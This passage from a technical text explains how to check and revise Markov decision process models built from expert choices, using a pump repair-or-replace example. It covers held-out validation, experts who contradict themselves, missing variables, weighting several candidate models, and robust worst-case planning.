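**Does the model predict choices that it was not fitted to?** The reviewer sets aside some of the expert's choices before the program corrects the model. If the true p is 0.7, the mechanic should replace the pump whenever a new one costs less than 45. A model with p = 0.756 predicts replacement only below about 40, so it wrongly predicts a repair at 43. A model with p = 0 predicts replacement at any price below 108, so it wrongly predicts a replacement at 60. The direction of the mistake shows whether the correction was too small or too large.

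The test choices should vary the situation as well as the price. The false flood penalty of 106, for example, matched the mechanic's choices at every price but failed on a pump with a new part. Choices that the original model already predicted correctly are also weak evidence for the revision. Even if a model predicts ten choices out of ten, its error rate could still be as high as 26%, the 95% upper confidence bound.

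**What else has changed?** The program lists every state where the old and new models recommend different actions. Suppose the model records part age and load but wrongly gives old parts the same p of 0.9 as new ones. The mechanic has objected only to repairing an old part under a normal load:

| Part and load | Original model | Old parts corrected to p = 0.7 | Penalty of 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, normal | Repair | Repair | Replace |
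| New, heavy | Repair | Repair | Replace |
| Old, normal | Repair | Replace | Replace |
| Old, heavy | Repair | Replace | Replace |

The penalty changes the advice for pumps with new parts, although the mechanic had no complaint about that advice. He should see an explanation of each change before accepting it. Khan extended his system to compare two actions by filling in the same templates for both. For the old pump, the comparison would list a running pump in the morning as occurring 0.98 times after a replacement and 0.63 times after a repair. If there are many changes, the reviewer can start with the states that occur most often and where the choice of action matters most.

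**Does the model still fit its data?** If p is 0.7, the chance of at least 9 successes in 10 repairs is 15%, so a log that short is compatible with the correction. But 900 successes in 1,000 repairs would not be, because the expected number is 700, with a standard deviation of about 14. In that case, either the mechanic is wrong about p or the log describes different pumps. If the log covers only new parts, the modeller should keep 0.9 for those and find separate evidence for old ones. This check is especially useful outside experiments, where nobody can measure the KL divergence from the true model. Khan's flat refinement satisfied its constraints but ended up further from the truth, so it would have passed the first check.

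### Experts who contradict themselves or each other

Suppose the mechanic replaces a pump when a new one costs 40, but repairs an identical pump when a new one costs 30. The first choice requires pq to be at most 0.68, and the second requires it to be at least 0.78. Khan's method would set pq to 0.73, midway between these bounds, and the planner would then recommend the opposite of the mechanic's choice in both cases.

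A better approach is to look for the choice that doesn't fit by having the program leave out each one in turn and solve the problem again. With only these two choices, removing either resolves the conflict. If the mechanic also replaced a pump when a new one cost 42, only removing the repair at 30 makes the remaining choices consistent. The reviewer should then show him that case again, without assuming that he made a mistake. He may have misread the price, but the supplier may also have been closed that evening.

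If two mechanics disagree, the program should fit a model to each one's choices before combining them. One may work mostly on old pumps and the other on new ones, so both could be right about the pumps they know. Counting outcomes in the repair records can settle a disagreement about how often the same kind of repair succeeds. If the mechanics disagree about how much a dry cellar is worth, the owner has to decide, because more records won't help.

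Khan's probabilistic constraints can allow for an expert's mistakes, but not every conflict should be treated as a mistake. If the expert makes the same apparent mistake whenever a bearing grinds, the model is probably missing a variable.

### When no parameter values will work

Suppose the mechanic repairs one pump and replaces another, but the model represents both pumps as the same state. Both constraints hold only if pq is exactly 0.68, where the two actions tie. If each chosen action must be strictly better, no model satisfies both constraints. Yet both choices are right if the first pump has a clogged filter and the second has a worn bearing.

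Khan's students wanted the course planner to consider their interests and career plans, which are missing variables of this kind. The advisers also considered these, along with stereotypes about subjects and professors. Two students with the same record but different career plans are in the same state of Khan's model, so the model has to give them the same recommendation. Changing the pass probabilities or the rewards for degree requirements could change that recommendation, but only for both students at once. Khan told the advisers that the model could be extended to include such preferences.

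To find a missing variable, the reviewer can show the expert two cases that the model treats as identical and ask what differs. The modeller then adds the variable, the probabilities that depend on it, and any rewards it affects. If the old log doesn't record which bearings were worn, the modeller can't calculate separate success rates from it, so someone has to collect new records or ask the mechanic for estimates. The model with the new variable must also predict choices set aside for testing. Adding the day of the week might remove a contradiction between a repair on Monday and a replacement on Tuesday, but it probably wouldn't help predict the mechanic's choices next week.

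*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes, 2019) presents a method for an agent that begins unaware of factors critical to success. The agent learns from its own exploration and from expert help, and is guaranteed to converge to near-optimal behaviour. In the experiments, agents learned faster when they kept what they knew after discovering a new possibility. For the pump, this would mean keeping the estimate of q when adding the bearing to the model, if the bearing affects only whether a repair works. An adviser to real students or pump owners usually can't explore as freely as this method requires.

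### Planning with several corrections

When several models pass the checks, the planner can keep them all and give each a weight. Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, tested this on 24 simulated devices. A device has two stages, and each stage accepts or rejects a combination of four on-off settings according to a hidden rule. The controller starts with a wrong rule for each stage and six observations. The method works as follows:

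1. List every rule up to a certain size that fits the observations, and give each a weight.
2. For each available pair of settings, add the weights of the rules that would accept them. This gives the probabilities p_A and p_B that the two stages succeed.
3. Compute the expected cost of trying the pair, with a backup if either stage fails:

$$L = c_A + p_A c_B + b\,(1 - p_A p_B)$$

4. Buy a test if it should reduce the expected cost by more than its price. Remove any rules that the result contradicts.
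5. Choose the cheapest pair, or go straight to the backup, which always works and costs b = 8.

In one example, the best choice before testing was the backup, at a cost of 8. A test costing 1 had a 0.278 chance of a result that would lower the expected cost to 3.41, a saving of 4.59. Otherwise the cost would remain 8. The expected saving was therefore 0.278 × 4.59, or about 1.28, which exceeded the cost of the test and made it worth running. The result was favourable, and the task cost 4.25 including the test.

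A test has no value if the same action is best whatever the result. If Replace is the best action under all the remaining pump models, the owner doesn't need to tell them apart tonight. He would need to if someone offered him a standby for 14 and it was worth the price under some of the models but not others.

Hwang and Won compared three ways of weighting the rules. The first used a single rule for each stage, generated by the language model GPT-6 Astra. The second gave half the weight to that rule and spread the other half equally over all the compatible rules. The third weighted all the compatible rules equally. The table shows total costs over 1,536 tasks:

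| | Generated rule only | Half on the generated rule | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, no tests | 9,227 | 9,030 | 9,264 |
| Separate tasks, tests cost 0.25 | – | 8,323 | 8,378 |
| Separate tasks, tests cost 1 | – | 9,019 | 9,132 |
| Repeated work, no tests | – | 8,500 | 7,960 |
| Repeated work, up to four tests per device | – | 8,069 | 7,978 |

On separate tasks without tests, keeping alternatives helped only when the generated rule still had extra weight. Even then, it reduced cost by only 2.1%, with lower costs on 8 devices, the same on 7 and higher on 9. Tests helped most when their cost was low. When Hwang and Won also included the cost of resetting and preparing the device, testing no longer reduced the total cost on separate tasks.

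In repeated work, where the controller also learned from the outcomes of ordinary tasks, equal weights did better than extra weight on the generated rule. The controller went straight to the backup 571 times with equal weights and 741 times with extra weight, and using the backup provides no information about the rules. The generated rule was wrong for 32 of the 48 stages. Ordinary tasks exposed 30 of these errors with equal weights and 16 with extra weight.

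In a harder test with eight settings per stage, the method that kept all the compatible rules correctly predicted 599 of 768 new outcomes, compared with 568 for the generated rule. The cost saving was small, and its confidence interval included zero.

These devices were easier to diagnose than a pump. Their rules had no randomness, so one observation could eliminate a rule. One failed pump repair only raises the odds of p = 0.756 over p = 0.9 by a factor of about 2.4. The correct rule was also always among the candidates, but a list of pump models would lack the correct one if every model left out the bearing.

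The method also keeps separate beliefs about the two stages, which would be a mistake for the pump. Suppose the remaining models are (0.75, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.75), with equal weight. Repair is worth 57.5 in both, so Replace is better. If the program averages p and q separately and then multiplies the averages, it gets 0.825 × 0.825, values Repair at 58.1, and wrongly recommends it. It should evaluate each action in every model before averaging the values.

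### Planning for the worst case

A planner may have no reliable weights for the candidate models, or its owner may care more about avoiding a bad result than about the average. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that choose one policy for many models, maximising either its expected or its worst-case performance.

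A robust MDP allows a whole set 𝒫 of transition functions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes how to construct the set from confidence intervals around observed frequencies. The planner then chooses the policy whose worst result over the set is best:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

Here R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π under transition function P. In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) put upper and lower bounds on each transition probability and reward. Their algorithm computes a range of values for each state instead of a single number.

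Suppose p and q each lie between 0.75 and 0.9. A repair is then worth between 0.75 × 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 46.25 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 71. A replacement is worth 58, so the worst-case planner chooses it. The better choice depends on p and q only if a new pump costs between 27 and 51.75. If it costs less, Replace is better for all values of p and q in the range, and if it costs more, Repair is.

When an action has more than two possible outcomes, the probabilities must still add up to 1. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (2024) gives a simple procedure for assigning them. The program first assigns every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then gives the remaining probability to the worst state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the second worst, and so on.

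The pump calculation combines the lowest p with the lowest q because it assumes rectangularity. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this common assumption as an adversary choosing the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The assumption makes the problem much easier to solve, but *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) notes that it can be very conservative when the probabilities depend on common factors.

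The worst-case planner is too conservative here if the only remaining models are (0.75, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.75), because neither is the pair (0.75, 0.75) that produced the worst case. A repair is worth 57.5 in both models, so the owner should pay at most 40.5 for a new pump, but the worst-case planner would pay up to 51.75. With so few models, it is better to calculate the result for each one and take the worst.

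A worst-case policy can also depend on past outcomes. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, one of which always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The better action is fixed but unknown, and the planner chooses between the two every second step. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores past outcomes chooses at random every time and guarantees an expected total of about 2.4. A policy that chooses at random once and then uses the result to pick the better action every time guarantees about 4.3.

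The pump owner can't learn this way if the worst case leads him to replace every pump, because he will never record another repair. If he owns several pumps, he could repair a few whose failure would do little damage, such as those that water a garden, and use the results to narrow the bounds on p and q.
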